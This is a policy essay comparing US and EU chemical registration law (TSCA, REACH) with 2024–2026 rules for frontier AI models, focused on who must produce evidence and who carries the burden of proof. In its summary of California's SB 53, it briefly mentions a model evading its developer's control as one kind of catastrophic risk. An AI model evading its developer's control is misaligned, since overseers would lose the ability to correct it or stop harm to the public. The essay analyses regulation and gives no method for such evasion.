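# What chemical registration laws teach about governing general-purpose AI models

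## The two chemical laws and the AI rules they are compared with

Chemical registration laws require companies that make or import industrial chemicals to give a public authority information about them, usually before selling them. The two most influential are the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976 and overhauled in 2016, and a 2006 European Union regulation known as REACH, short for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs TSCA, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki does most of the work under REACH.

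In the past few years the EU and several American states have adopted rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The heaviest duties fall on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. Like chemical regulators for the past fifty years, the officials who apply these rules must oversee many products with little evidence about their safety, and the companies know far more than the state does. Some of the solutions tried in chemical law worked reasonably well and others failed badly. People designing AI rules can learn from that record if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

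### Why chemicals needed laws of their own

Before 1976, US law regulated chemicals according to their use. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives had to satisfy an agency before selling, but makers of solvents, flame retardants or the ingredients of plastics did not, although tens of thousands of such substances were in use. Officials usually encountered one of these only after it had reached the air, a river or a workplace. Companies had little reason to test voluntarily, because tests cost money and a firm that got a bad result could lose its market or be sued, while a competitor that had never tested could go on selling.

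The harms also tend to come late. Mesothelioma, the cancer of the lining of the lungs that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure. American production of PCBs, oily compounds that insulated transformers and capacitors, began in 1929. Researchers found them throughout the food chain only in the 1960s, and in 1976 Congress banned their manufacture in TSCA itself. Because of these delays, customers and courts cannot do much of the regulator's work. By the time anyone falls ill, the substance is in millions of buildings or in the soil, and the victim may be unable to show whose product it was.

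### TSCA

Under TSCA, the EPA compiled an inventory of the chemical substances that companies were already making, importing or processing in the United States. Substances on the inventory count as existing, and all others count as new. The original act let existing substances stay on sale without testing.

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The notice gives the chemical's identity, intended uses, expected volume and likely worker exposure, along with any test results the company already has. The act does not require the company to run a minimum set of tests first, so EPA scientists often have to estimate a new chemical's hazards from its structure and from data on similar substances. Under the original act, a company could go ahead if the agency had not acted within the 90 days. Once production starts, the chemical joins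 the inventory.

The EPA has two further powers that also apply to existing substances. It can require companies to test a chemical, but for forty years it could do so only by writing a formal rule, and only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it was substantial. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could require companies to produce any. It can also restrict a chemical that presents an unreasonable risk, with measures ranging from warning labels to a ban. Until 2016 it had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

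GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a comparison of TSCA and REACH by the audit office of Congress, reported that critics questioned whether TSCA gave the EPA adequate tools. It also noted that the EU had just revised its own policy to better identify and reduce chemical risks. In 2016, Congress amended TSCA with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before production can begin, and it can order tests without first making a rule. It must identify high-priority existing chemicals, keep at least twenty of them under evaluation at a time, and normally finish each evaluation within three years. It may not consider costs when judging whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The amendments also removed the "least burdensome" condition.

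### REACH

The European regulation has four parts, listed in order in its name, and the first is registration. Any company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year in the EU must file a dossier with ECHA on the substance's identity, uses, hazards and safe handling. The more the company makes or imports each year, the more test data the dossier must contain. This rule, known by the slogan "no data, no market", applies to old substances as well as new ones, although companies had until 2018 to register the last of the old ones. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete but does not judge at this stage whether the substance is safe. If the agency raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production.

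In the evaluation that follows, ECHA examines a share of the dossiers to see whether they meet the legal requirements and decides on companies' proposals for further animal tests. National authorities look more closely at particular substances that worry them and can obtain more data.

Authorisation is much stricter and covers far fewer chemicals. It applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or that persist and build up in living things. When the European Commission puts a substance on the authorisation list, it sets a cut-off date, after which companies may use the substance only with the Commission's permission for that use. Restriction, the last part, lets the EU limit or ban the manufacture, sale or use of a chemical in every member state, whatever the quantity.

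### The AI rules as of December 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 and takes effect in stages. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The act calls the most capable models "models with systemic risk" and identifies them mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists four extra duties for providers of these models: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting incidents, and cybersecurity. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the criterion. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU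 to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The act states the extra duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSIS, the final code commits signatories to outside evaluation of their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signatories also agree to give the AI Office a report on each of these models around the time of its release.

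The EU amended the act in 2026 with a package called the AI Omnibus, which the Council finally approved in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Enforcement of the general-purpose rules started on schedule, but the package delayed other parts of the act. Rules for certain high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, moved to December 2027, and rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products moved to August 2028. The package also added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images, which takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

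California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026, the effective date given by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Before or at the release of a new model, large developers must publish a report that summarizes their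 risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

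Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. The text on file with the New York State Senate also includes a requirement that California's law lacks. From 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years and share the office's running costs.

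Illinois has joined these two states, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). According to CSIS, the Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York wrote into drafts and then dropped.

The federal government has a voluntary arrangement with AI companies rather than a statute. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026, companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House settled the details in August but has not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice is disputed, because later in the month the order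 was signed, the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

Federal law could still displace the state laws. SB 53 provides for this: it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, that is, overrides it. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An order cannot repeal a state statute, though, and the proposals that could are still drafts:

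- A bipartisan House draft would block state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- A Senate draft would override state laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- OpenAI has proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes.

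After the November midterms, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork would probably last for now and that a federal standard was possible.

### Registration, approval and licensing

People who argue about AI rules often use "registration," "approval" and "licensing" loosely, but the differences determine what a company can do while evidence is missing. Registration requires a company to file set information with an authority before selling a product. The authority may check that the file is complete, but filing is not approval. Under an approval rule, nobody may sell the product until an authority has judged the evidence and approved it. Licensing allows a person or company to carry on an activity under certain conditions, which the authority can enforce by withdrawing permission. A new drug needs approval, and the doctor who prescribes it needs a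 license. Disclosure is less strict than all three, since a company publishes information but files nothing with an authority.

In the AI debate, "licensing" often means approval of individual models. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful frontier models in 2023. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the federal arrangement of 2026 a de facto licensing system. His concern is the release of models, so in the terms above he is describing approval.

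| Regime | Company's duty before sale or release | Can an authority hold the product back beforehand? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, new substance | Notify the EPA 90 days before production | Yes, production waits for a finding | Close to approval since 2016 |
| TSCA, existing substance | None in general | No, but the EPA can restrict it later | Below registration |
| REACH, one tonne a year or more | File a dossier | Only if the file is incomplete | Registration |
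| REACH, authorisation list | Obtain permission for the use | Yes | Approval |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Notify the Commission, document the model | No, but the Commission can act later | Between disclosure and registration |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report | No | Disclosure |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish the same, file a company statement | Only if no statement is on file | Disclosure for models, registration for companies |
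| US federal arrangement | None in law | Not under the order | Voluntary access |

The EU's AI rules resemble chemical registration in requiring companies to prepare a file, but a provider keeps most of the technical documentation itself and gives it to the AI Office on request. A chemical company cannot lawfully sell until it has submitted its dossier to ECHA. A provider that signs the Code of Practice comes closer to the chemical model, because the AI Office then receives a safety report without asking for it.

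New York's clause has the legal form of registration and is worded as strictly as anything in REACH, since it allows no model without a statement. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials, but doesn't describe what the model can do. The developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments on its own website, with redactions where needed to protect trade secrets or security. The new office can write further reporting rules, so developers may later have to file more information.

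### Earlier comparisons

Leigh Dodds (2020) made the comparison in a blog post he called a thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* He started from the principle of "no data, no market" and the way European law pushes companies that register the same substance to share test results. Under his scheme, AI companies would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols, share data and split the costs. He had in mind "well-defined applications" such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and he conceded that the scheme suits uses with similar data needs, of which there may be few. General-purpose models are not well-defined applications, so his argument is weakest for the models that now get the most attention. The American rules he describes, with fees for relying on another firm's data and arbitration over the price,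 are those of pesticide law, and he does not mention TSCA.

Four years later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed proposal for national governments to keep a central database of frontier models, which developers would have to report before public deployment. Each entry would include the model's size, the computation and data used in training, the developer's evaluation results and a summary of how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would confirm or update entries twice a year. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that those models are registered, and developers that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their turnover as a penalty. The proposal excludes licensing and mandatory standards. It also sets the threshold for inclusion above the models already on the market, which amounts to grandfathering,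 the exemption of existing products from duties on new ones.

McKernon and colleagues cite REACH as a precedent, alongside the registries of the US Food and Drug Administration and the controls on nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and they note that REACH requires more safety data than the food and drug registries do. REACH is good evidence that governments can run a large registry. It is weaker evidence that a registry on its own makes anyone safer, because Europe combines registration with evaluation, authorisation and restriction, and the proposal adopts only registration. McKernon and colleagues would answer that governments can build later rules on a registry. Their comparison also leaves out that a REACH registrant may have to pay for new tests, whereas they want AI developers to report information that mostly exists already, at little extra cost. In that respect the proposed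 registry is closer to a TSCA notice, in which a company submits whatever test results it already has.

The third work, *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), is relevant to the choice of comparison. This survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy searched across US federal agencies for case studies relevant to advanced AI. It scored agencies on five measures: the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, large fines against S&P 500 companies, the use of risk assessments, and the use of uncertainty assessments. The EPA was at or above the 95th percentile on all five. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, it scored 1, the Federal Reserve came second with 0.54, and the average was 0.03.

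That ranking is only a reason to look at the EPA, and the survey warns readers not to take it as an endorsement. Several of the measures count words in the federal code, and the top-scoring EPA regulation concerns hazardous air pollutants, which the agency controls under a different statute from TSCA. The researchers also tried to measure how far agencies concentrate on rare catastrophes, which may be the most important measure for frontier AI, but they had to discard the results as invalid.

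### When a lesson carries over

Chemicals and AI models are alike in some ways and different in many, and listing the similarities settles little. A rule's record in one industry is evidence about another only if the feature that made the rule work or fail is present in both. Testing this requires establishing what the rule did, finding out why, and then looking for the same cause in AI.

Some of the causes at work in chemical regulation are also present in AI, and others are not. EPA scientists had to estimate the hazards of new chemicals because companies had not run the tests and were not required to. An AI developer likewise decides which evaluations to run on an unreleased model, and officials see only what it chooses to give them unless a law requires more. European law, however, makes companies share certain test results largely to spare animals from repeated experiments. Repeating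 a model evaluation does no comparable harm, so if sharing is a good idea for AI, it must be for other reasons.

The comparison is harder when the reason for a chemical rule applies to some AI models but not others. Part of the argument for checking chemicals before sale is that nobody can take them back. PCBs, for example, were still in rivers and in people long after production stopped. This argument applies fully to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer can quickly shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, so the argument for checking that model before release has to rest on harm that happens before the shutdown.

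## Who must prove what before a product is sold

Roughly, TSCA puts the burden of proof on the government and REACH puts it on industry, but the burden has parts that a law can assign separately. The party with the burden of production must generate the evidence and hand it over. The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A product law also needs a default outcome, which determines whether companies may sell the product while the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

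Suppose nobody knows whether a solvent causes cancer. One law might make the manufacturer pay for a two-year animal study, let it sell the solvent in the meantime, and then require the state to prove from the results that the solvent is too dangerous. Another might make the manufacturer pay for the same study but keep the solvent off the market until the manufacturer has convinced an agency that it is safe. If the study is ambiguous, the solvent stays on sale under the first law and never reaches the market under the second.

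### Testing under the original TSCA

For a chemical already on sale, the original TSCA set all three against the EPA. The chemical stayed on the market, the EPA had to show that it was dangerous, and the EPA also had to act before anyone ran the tests that might show it. Stephenson (2006), in *Actions Are Needed to Improve the Effectiveness of EPA's Chemical Review Program*, testimony to a Senate committee from an official of GAO, set out what the agency had to do:

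1. Find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.
2. Find also that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment had, or might have, substantial exposure to it.
3. Propose a rule that ordered the tests, take public comments and issue a final rule, which could take from 2 to 10 years.
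4. Wait for the companies to run the tests.
5. If the results looked bad, write a second rule to restrict the chemical, and support it with substantial evidence that the risk was unreasonable.

The difficulty was at step 2. To order a toxicity test, the EPA needed some reason to suspect toxicity, which it often lacked because nobody had done the test. It could instead base the order on production and exposure, but companies held most of the exposure data. EPA officials told Stephenson's office that they might need one rule to collect the data companies already had and another to order new tests. Industry representatives considered these powers adequate because the agency could collect what companies had and then decide whether it needed more. The statute did allow this, but the process was unworkable for a regulator with thousands of chemicals to review. The EPA ordered tests on fewer than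 200 chemicals in its first 25 years under the act.

The rules also gave companies little reason to hurry. A manufacturer could keep selling a chemical while the EPA wrote its rule, and testing could only make the manufacturer's position worse. A company that tested a chemical and found it harmless generally had no duty to send the EPA the result, so the agency lacked evidence of safety as well as evidence of harm.

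The EPA did better with new chemicals, although it knew even less about them. According to Stephenson, the agency estimated that only about 15 percent of notices contained any health or safety test data. It could not order a company to generate more data. But if the information was insufficient and the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, the EPA could restrict or block production until data arrived. Companies withdrew over 1,700 notices, sometimes after the EPA had signalled that it planned controls, and accepted orders on over 1,300 other chemicals. Over the same period, the agency restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

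The comparison is imperfect because some companies withdrew after doubting that the chemical would sell, and a chemical not yet on the market has no customers to defend it. But the difference is large, and the quality of the EPA's evidence cannot explain it, because the evidence on new chemicals was worse. The more plausible explanation is that the EPA could delay a new chemical, which gave the company a reason to supply data or accept conditions.

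### The asbestos ban

The EPA tried hardest to use its power over existing chemicals in the case of asbestos. Starting in 1979, it reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. Flooring, roofing felt and clothing had to go by 1990, most brakes and other friction products by 1993, and the rest, including cement pipe, shingles and coatings, by 1996. The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

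Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that TSCA was a proper tool for regulating it, but found that the EPA had not proved what the law required to justify the ban.

The act required the agency to protect the public "using the least burdensome requirements" and listed the options, from a total ban through limits on quantity and bans on particular uses to warning labels and record-keeping. The court ruled that before the EPA could impose a total ban, it had to calculate the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the least burdensome, and show that nothing short of a ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The agency had compared only a total ban on asbestos production with no further regulation.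 It had rejected labels and stricter workplace rules without estimating how many lives they would save.

The court also objected to how the EPA had calculated the benefits. The agency had counted lives saved only until 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and had treated later ones as an unquantified extra. It had discounted benefits according to the date of exposure, and the court wanted it to use the date of injury. The difference is large for slow diseases. At the 3 percent rate the EPA used, preventing an exposure today that would kill someone in thirty years counts as one life by the agency's method and about 0.4 by the court's.

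Even on the EPA's own figures, the cost per life saved was very high for some products. Banning asbestos shingles would cost $23 million to $34 million and save about a third of a life, and banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life. The EPA's totals put the whole ban at roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, because friction products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the benefits. The court was "tempted" to uphold the ban on friction products, but the EPA had not examined the danger of the substitutes. A study commissioned by the agency warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe, PVC, involved a known carcinogen. Judge Smith wrote that a death counts the same whether asbestos or its replacement causes it.

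The EPA had tried to shift part of the burden of proof to companies. Its rule let a company apply for an exemption if no substitute for its product appeared in time, and the agency argued that this justified banning products that had no substitute yet. The court disagreed because the exemption required the company to convince the EPA, whereas TSCA required the EPA to justify a ban. The surviving part of the ban covered future uses of asbestos and products that nobody was making or importing in the United States when the EPA issued the rule. The court did not require a cost-benefit calculation for these, since nobody could perform one for products that did not exist.

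The point about substitutes was reasonable, since a ban does not make drivers safer if they die because their new brakes fail. The requirement to estimate the cost of every regulatory option was more damaging. It made a ban, the strongest remedy, the hardest to justify, and the work grew with the number of products that contained the chemical. According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA did not try again to ban a chemical under the act after the decision, and the law came to look ineffective until Congress rewrote it.

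### The 2016 amendments

The amendments changed each of the three elements. On production, the EPA can now order tests when it needs the results to evaluate an existing chemical or review a new one, without first finding that the chemical might be dangerous. This removes the trap at step 2, although the agency still has to justify each order. In 2024, a federal appeals court vacated an order that companies test the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane for long-term harm to birds. But as JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order* explains, the court rejected the industry's argument that the EPA must first show that birds encounter the solvent at potentially toxic levels, an argument that would have been much stronger before 2016. The EPA only had to show that it needed the information for its evaluation.

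Congress now requires a company to wait for one of three EPA findings before making a new chemical. If the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the EPA must restrict it. If the information is insufficient, or the chemical may present such a risk, the EPA must issue an order that protects against the risk, and the company can begin production only on the order's terms. If the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can begin production freely. The company can no longer start just because the EPA missed its deadline. Inconclusive evidence now counts against the company, although it usually leads only to restrictions on how the company can make or use the chemical.

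Existing chemicals can still be sold by default, and the EPA still has the burden of persuasion. Congress tried to lighten that burden by separating risk from cost, which the 1991 court had considered together. The agency first decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and considers costs only when choosing among restrictions.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) described the first court case about the kind of restriction that the 2016 law requires. The case concerned methylene chloride, which is used in paint strippers and adhesives. The solvent can cause cancer and can kill workers who breathe too much of it. According to Bergeson's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (2026), the EPA evaluated 53 uses in 2020 and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health. The agency later replaced these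 findings with a single determination for the whole substance, and in 2024 it banned 40 of the uses and strictly limited the other 13.

On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule and the determination in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) gives the fullest account of its reasons. The court held that the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk for each use. It also rejected the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, because it found too little evidence for it. The court further held that the act allows restrictions only to the extent necessary to remove the unreasonable risk, and that the EPA had not justified how strict its restrictions were. The agency had set a limit of 2 parts per million averaged over eight hours, compared with 25 under existing workplace rules.

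The ruling on protective equipment shows how the burden of persuasion works in practice. Some workers wear respirators and gloves and others don't, so the EPA had to make an assumption about their use. It chose the one that would protect workers if the evidence was poor, but the court required evidence for that assumption too. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) adds that the agency cannot dismiss information in its record without a robust justification. Congress deleted the "least burdensome" condition in 2016, but by Jones's account the court now gives part of the same effect to the words "to the extent necessary", which were already in the act.

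This case is weaker evidence of how much proof the law requires than it would be if the EPA had defended its rule. According to an Environmental Law Institute summary of the litigation, the EPA changed its position under a new administration and told the court that it would not defend two of the main points, the single determination and the assumption about equipment. The practical result is the same, though. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, written for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, complains that the EPA is starting again after twelve years of work. When a law leaves a product on sale until the state proves its case, the public also bears the risk that a later government will not want to prove it.

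The next test may again involve asbestos. As of April 2026, a challenge to the EPA's 2024 rule on chrysotile, the type still in commercial use, was pending in the same court, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). The EPA was also preparing a rule that would let it exclude some uses and exposures from its evaluations.

### "No data, no market"

Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", reverses the order of events in TSCA. The EPA had to act before a company tested anything, whereas a European company must, before it sells, submit the required data or justify omitting it, even if regulators don't suspect harm.

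REACH's rule of "no data, no market" puts the burden of production on companies, which cannot sell a substance until they file data on it. The regulation says that companies are responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm, but they do not have to convince anyone of this before selling. To restrict a registered substance, a member state or ECHA must prepare a case that its risk is unacceptable, and the Commission decides. Officials start with a file of data, which the EPA seldom had, but they still bear the burden of persuasion.

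Authorisation moves that burden too. A company that wants to keep using a listed substance after the cut-off date must show that it adequately controls the risk. If it cannot, or if the law recognises no safe level for the substance, it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The EPA lost the asbestos case on these questions, which in Europe the company has to answer.

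In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the EU's General Court annulled a permission that let a company go on selling two lead pigments for uses such as road markings. The Commission had granted it although it was unclear whether safer pigments could replace them. The court held that if uncertainty remains about alternatives after everyone has submitted evidence, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse permission.

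Even under authorisation, a company that applies in good time may keep using the substance after the cut-off date until the Commission decides, so a slow decision benefits the applicant.

### The AI rules on the same scales

The EU AI Act places the burden of production on providers of general-purpose models and, at two points, the burden of persuasion too. A provider whose model crosses the threshold for systemic risk can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject arguments that lack substance, and the model keeps its classification. A provider that does not follow the Code of Practice must show that it complies by other adequate means. But providers do not have to convince the Commission that a model is safe before releasing it. If the Commission wants a model restricted or withdrawn, it has to justify that while the model is on sale.

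California's SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own tests and sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. As under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), though, the state would have had to prove that risk. New York's RAISE Act forbids a developer to release a model without a statement on file, but the statement contains no safety evidence.

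| Regime | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, existing substance, before 2016 | Companies, but only after an EPA rule | The EPA | Sale continues |
| TSCA, existing substance, now | Companies, if the EPA orders tests | The EPA | Sale continues |
| TSCA, new substance, before 2016 | Companies hand over what they have | Mostly the EPA | No production for 90 days, then sale |
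| TSCA, new substance, now | The same, but the EPA can order tests | The company, usually through restrictions | No production until the EPA makes a finding |
| REACH registration | Companies | Authorities seeking a restriction | No sale until the company files |
| REACH authorisation | The applicant | The applicant | Use continues if the company applied in time |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The provider | Mostly the Commission | Sale continues |
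| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer, using tests it chooses | The state | Sale continues |
| US early-access framework | The developer, if it takes part | No published rule settles this | Sale, unless the government intervenes |

The executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement, so under its terms a company can sell a model without giving the government early access. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, as Conner recounted in *Lawfare* that October. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

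The government therefore changed the default for two products already on sale in a single step. In the methylene chloride case, the EPA needed years of hearings and a record that a court could examine line by line. Export-control law has no safety test that Anthropic could have tried to pass, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. This speed is an advantage if a model is dangerous. But a company cannot meet a burden of persuasion without being told what would count as persuasive, and outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction was justified or why it ended. The White House has not published the details of its framework, so these problems remain for the next model.

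The chemical cases show another problem with making an AI regulator prove its case first. In *East Fork*, the EPA lost partly because it had not justified its rule for each of 53 uses. A general-purpose model has no such list, because its users find new uses every day, so a law that required proof for each use would be unworkable. A court may read that requirement into a law if legislators borrow the phrase "unreasonable risk" without saying whether it applies to each use or to the model as a whole. SB 53 avoids part of the difficulty by defining catastrophic risk through kinds of harm, such as help with a biological weapon. A regulator can gather evidence about a model's ability to give that help without knowing every way customers use it.

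### Should developers carry the burden?

The argument that AI developers should have to prove their models are safe has three premises: developers hold the information about their models, they profit from them, and the harm may be irreversible. These premises support different duties, and someone can accept all three and still oppose requiring approval before release.

The premise that developers know more than outsiders is strong. A developer controls the unreleased model, the record of how it was trained, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can test a released model, as chemists can test any solvent they can buy, but by then it is on the market. This is a good reason for developers to bear the burden of production. It also supports giving them the burden of persuasion, since a company that loses when evidence is missing has a reason to look for it.

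The main objection is that no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. An evaluation may miss an ability because the testers wrote poor prompts, gave the model too few tools or stopped too early, and someone else may find it after release. If the developer must prove that a dangerous capability is absent, the rule amounts to a ban. Chemistry has the same problem, since an animal study that finds no tumours doesn't prove that a substance never causes cancer, so the law requires less than proof. A new chemical under TSCA must be "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. An AI law could require that testers of a stated level of skill, with stated tools and time, fail to get a given kind of help from the model.

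The objection is weaker against the burden of production alone, because a regulator learns more from imperfect evaluations than from none. But AI developers who design their own evaluations may, even in good faith, test in ways that find little. This risk is smaller in chemical testing because toxicologists broadly agree on what a standard animal study should involve. A law that requires evidence must therefore also address how thoroughly developers have to look for problems.

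The argument from profit is that companies, rather than the public, should pay to check the products they earn money from. This is a decent argument about cost, but it doesn't settle whether companies or officials should win when the evidence is unclear. The objection is that a burden that falls only on new products protects the old ones and the companies that sell them. Chemical tests could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Stephenson, and companies often dropped a new chemical with an uncertain market when the EPA asked for data. Some of those chemicals were probably safe, perhaps safer than the untested ones they would have replaced.

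How much this matters for frontier AI depends on which companies bear the duty. A company that spends over a hundred million dollars on training a model can afford a set of evaluations, and a law limited to such companies would not apply to most start-ups. Delay gives incumbents a more serious advantage. A chemical may sell for decades, so a year of testing takes up a small part of its commercial life, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. If a company already has an approved model on sale, a three-month review of a close competitor's model helps it a great deal. Legislators can reduce this advantage by setting firm deadlines and applying the same tests to models already on sale, but they can't remove it.

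The argument for prohibiting sale by default is that some harm can't be reversed. When officials can easily undo a mistake, it makes sense to let products out and withdraw the bad ones, but when they can't, there is more reason to wait. The argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models and for harms such as an engineered disease outbreak, and a uniform rule for all general-purpose models would be hard to defend on this ground.

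Delay also does harm, partly because people who cannot have a product use something else, as in the asbestos case. If officials hold back a carefully tested model, some customers will turn to an older one or to a foreign open-weight model with fewer safeguards, and others will go without a tool that might have found a security flaw before an attacker did. A regulator that ignores these effects repeats the EPA's mistake with asbestos brakes. But the Fifth Circuit required the agency to calculate such effects before it could act, which left the dangerous product on sale in the meantime. REACH authorisation handles the issue better because it lets the applicant argue that the alternatives are worse but requires the applicant to support that argument.

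Under the original TSCA, delay benefited the manufacturer and harmed people exposed to the chemical, who were unaware of the harm. Under an approval rule, delay harms the company and its customers, who notice and complain. Harm from an untested chemical takes longer to attract attention, which is one reason to doubt that political pressure alone will correct a default that favours sale too strongly.

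### Proposals for approval of frontier models

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval, with "no sale" as the default. The developer would have to produce the evidence and persuade the regulator. The paper starts from the history of American drug law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than a hundred people died. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress strengthened the law in 1962 to require the FDA's approval before sale. TSCA's rules for new chemicals changed in the same way in 2016, from a deadline for objecting to a required decision.

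*Certified Safe* proposes a procedure based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer would need to apply for permission before training a model above a high threshold of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test whether the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. The model could be sold, under stated conditions, only if it met every requirement. The paper argues that AI suits this scheme because few companies can build such models and they build them in similar ways.

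The best feature of the approval scheme in *Certified Safe* is its agreed list of requirements, which answers the complaint that developers would have to prove an open-ended negative. A developer would know in advance what evidence was enough, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026. But the list would be hard to write. *Certified Safe* cites the safety record of American airlines as evidence that certification works, but aviation regulators learned what to require from decades of investigated crashes. Nobody has a comparable record of how frontier models cause catastrophes. *Certified Safe* itself names writing requirements and designing reliable experiments as major challenges, and recommends work on both before a government adopts approval.

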